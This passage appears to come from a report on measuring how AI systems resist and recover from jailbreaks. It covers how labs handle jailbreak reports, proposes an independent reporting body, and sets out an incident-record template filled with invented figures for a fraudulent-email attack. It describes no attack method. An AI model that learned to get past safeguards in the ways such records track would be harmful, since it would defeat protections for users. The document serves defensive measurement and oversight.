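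Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which let users flag a bad response but not explain the method behind it. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers have to apply and sign agreements that can prevent them from discussing a jailbreak even after the company has fixed it. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a more permissive programme for cyber jailbreaks that offers no payment and requires no confidentiality agreement. Anthropic also gives users an email address for reporting jailbreaks, which doesn't by itself guarantee a reply or a date.

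These barriers bias any estimate of repair time. Companies that ignore reports leave no repair date, so a jailbreak in an unanswered report should count as unrepaired from the day the researcher sent the report until someone shows that the jailbreak has stopped working. Developers also grade the severity of most reports themselves, so a company could appear to fix serious jailbreaks faster by downgrading the ones it fixes slowly.

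Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent organisation that would receive reports, grade them, alert every affected company and publish repair times for each model. Software security has had such a body, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, but companies can still choose not to take part. The proposal seems worth trying for measurement alone, because an independent record of when each report arrived would stop developers from choosing the date from which they measure repair time. The organisation should also publish the number of unrepaired weaknesses.

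### A minimal incident record

A record of failures alone isn't enough to estimate resistance, because it leaves out the attacks the system resisted. Estimating basin size also requires letting the system try to recover without help, usually in a replay. The proposed record below therefore includes attempted attacks and replays as well as the five dates in an incident timeline. Its entries use invented figures for the fraudulent-email case.

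An attack that opens a new conversation counts as coming after a safe response. For misbehaviour without an attacker, the number of attempts is the number of tasks in which the same failure could have happened. If an event hasn't happened yet, the entry should be "not yet" with the date of the last check, so that an evaluator can treat it as censored.

| Field | Example entry | What it provides |
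|---|---|---|
| 1. Versions of the model, system prompt and safeguards, with the time of every change | New classifier on Wednesday at 15:00, new model the following Monday at 09:00 | Where one series ends and the next begins |
| 2. What failed, and the type and length of the disturbance | The whole service, under repeated attack from Monday at 09:00 to the following Monday | The conditions to which the estimates apply |
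| 3. Reference condition and required limit | 10 unsafe responses to 2,000 fixed requests, with a limit of 20 | The baseline for recovery |
| 4. Times of onset, detection, containment, repair and verification | Onset Monday 09:00, detection Wednesday 10:00, partial containment Wednesday 15:00, full containment, repair and verification the following Monday 09:00 | 49 hours to detection, 5 more to partial containment, and almost 5 days from detection to repair |
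| 5. Attack attempts that followed a safe response | 3,000 attempts from 301 accounts, of which 1,200 succeeded | Resistance of 0.60 per attempt |
| 6. Turns that followed an unsafe response | 1,000 under continued attack, of which 100 were safe, and 80 after it stopped, of which 60 were safe | Return rate of 0.10 per turn during the attack and 0.75 after it |
| 7. Why each unsafe run ended | 160 returned to safe responses, 700 users left, and the operator cut off 340 | How much censoring there was, and of what kind |
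| 8. Detectors used and their error rates | One classifier, which found 80 of 100 planted failures and flagged 5 of 10,000 safe responses | Corrections for missed failures and false alarms |
| 9. Settled behaviour on the same fixed requests | 12 unsafe responses out of 2,000, two weeks after the repair | Completeness of recovery: a gap of 0.1 percentage points, well within sampling error |
| 10. Replays on the original version, with the starting states, time limit and results | 200 failed conversations drawn at random from the incident, of which 150 returned within 20 turns without help | Basin size of 0.75 for failures like these |
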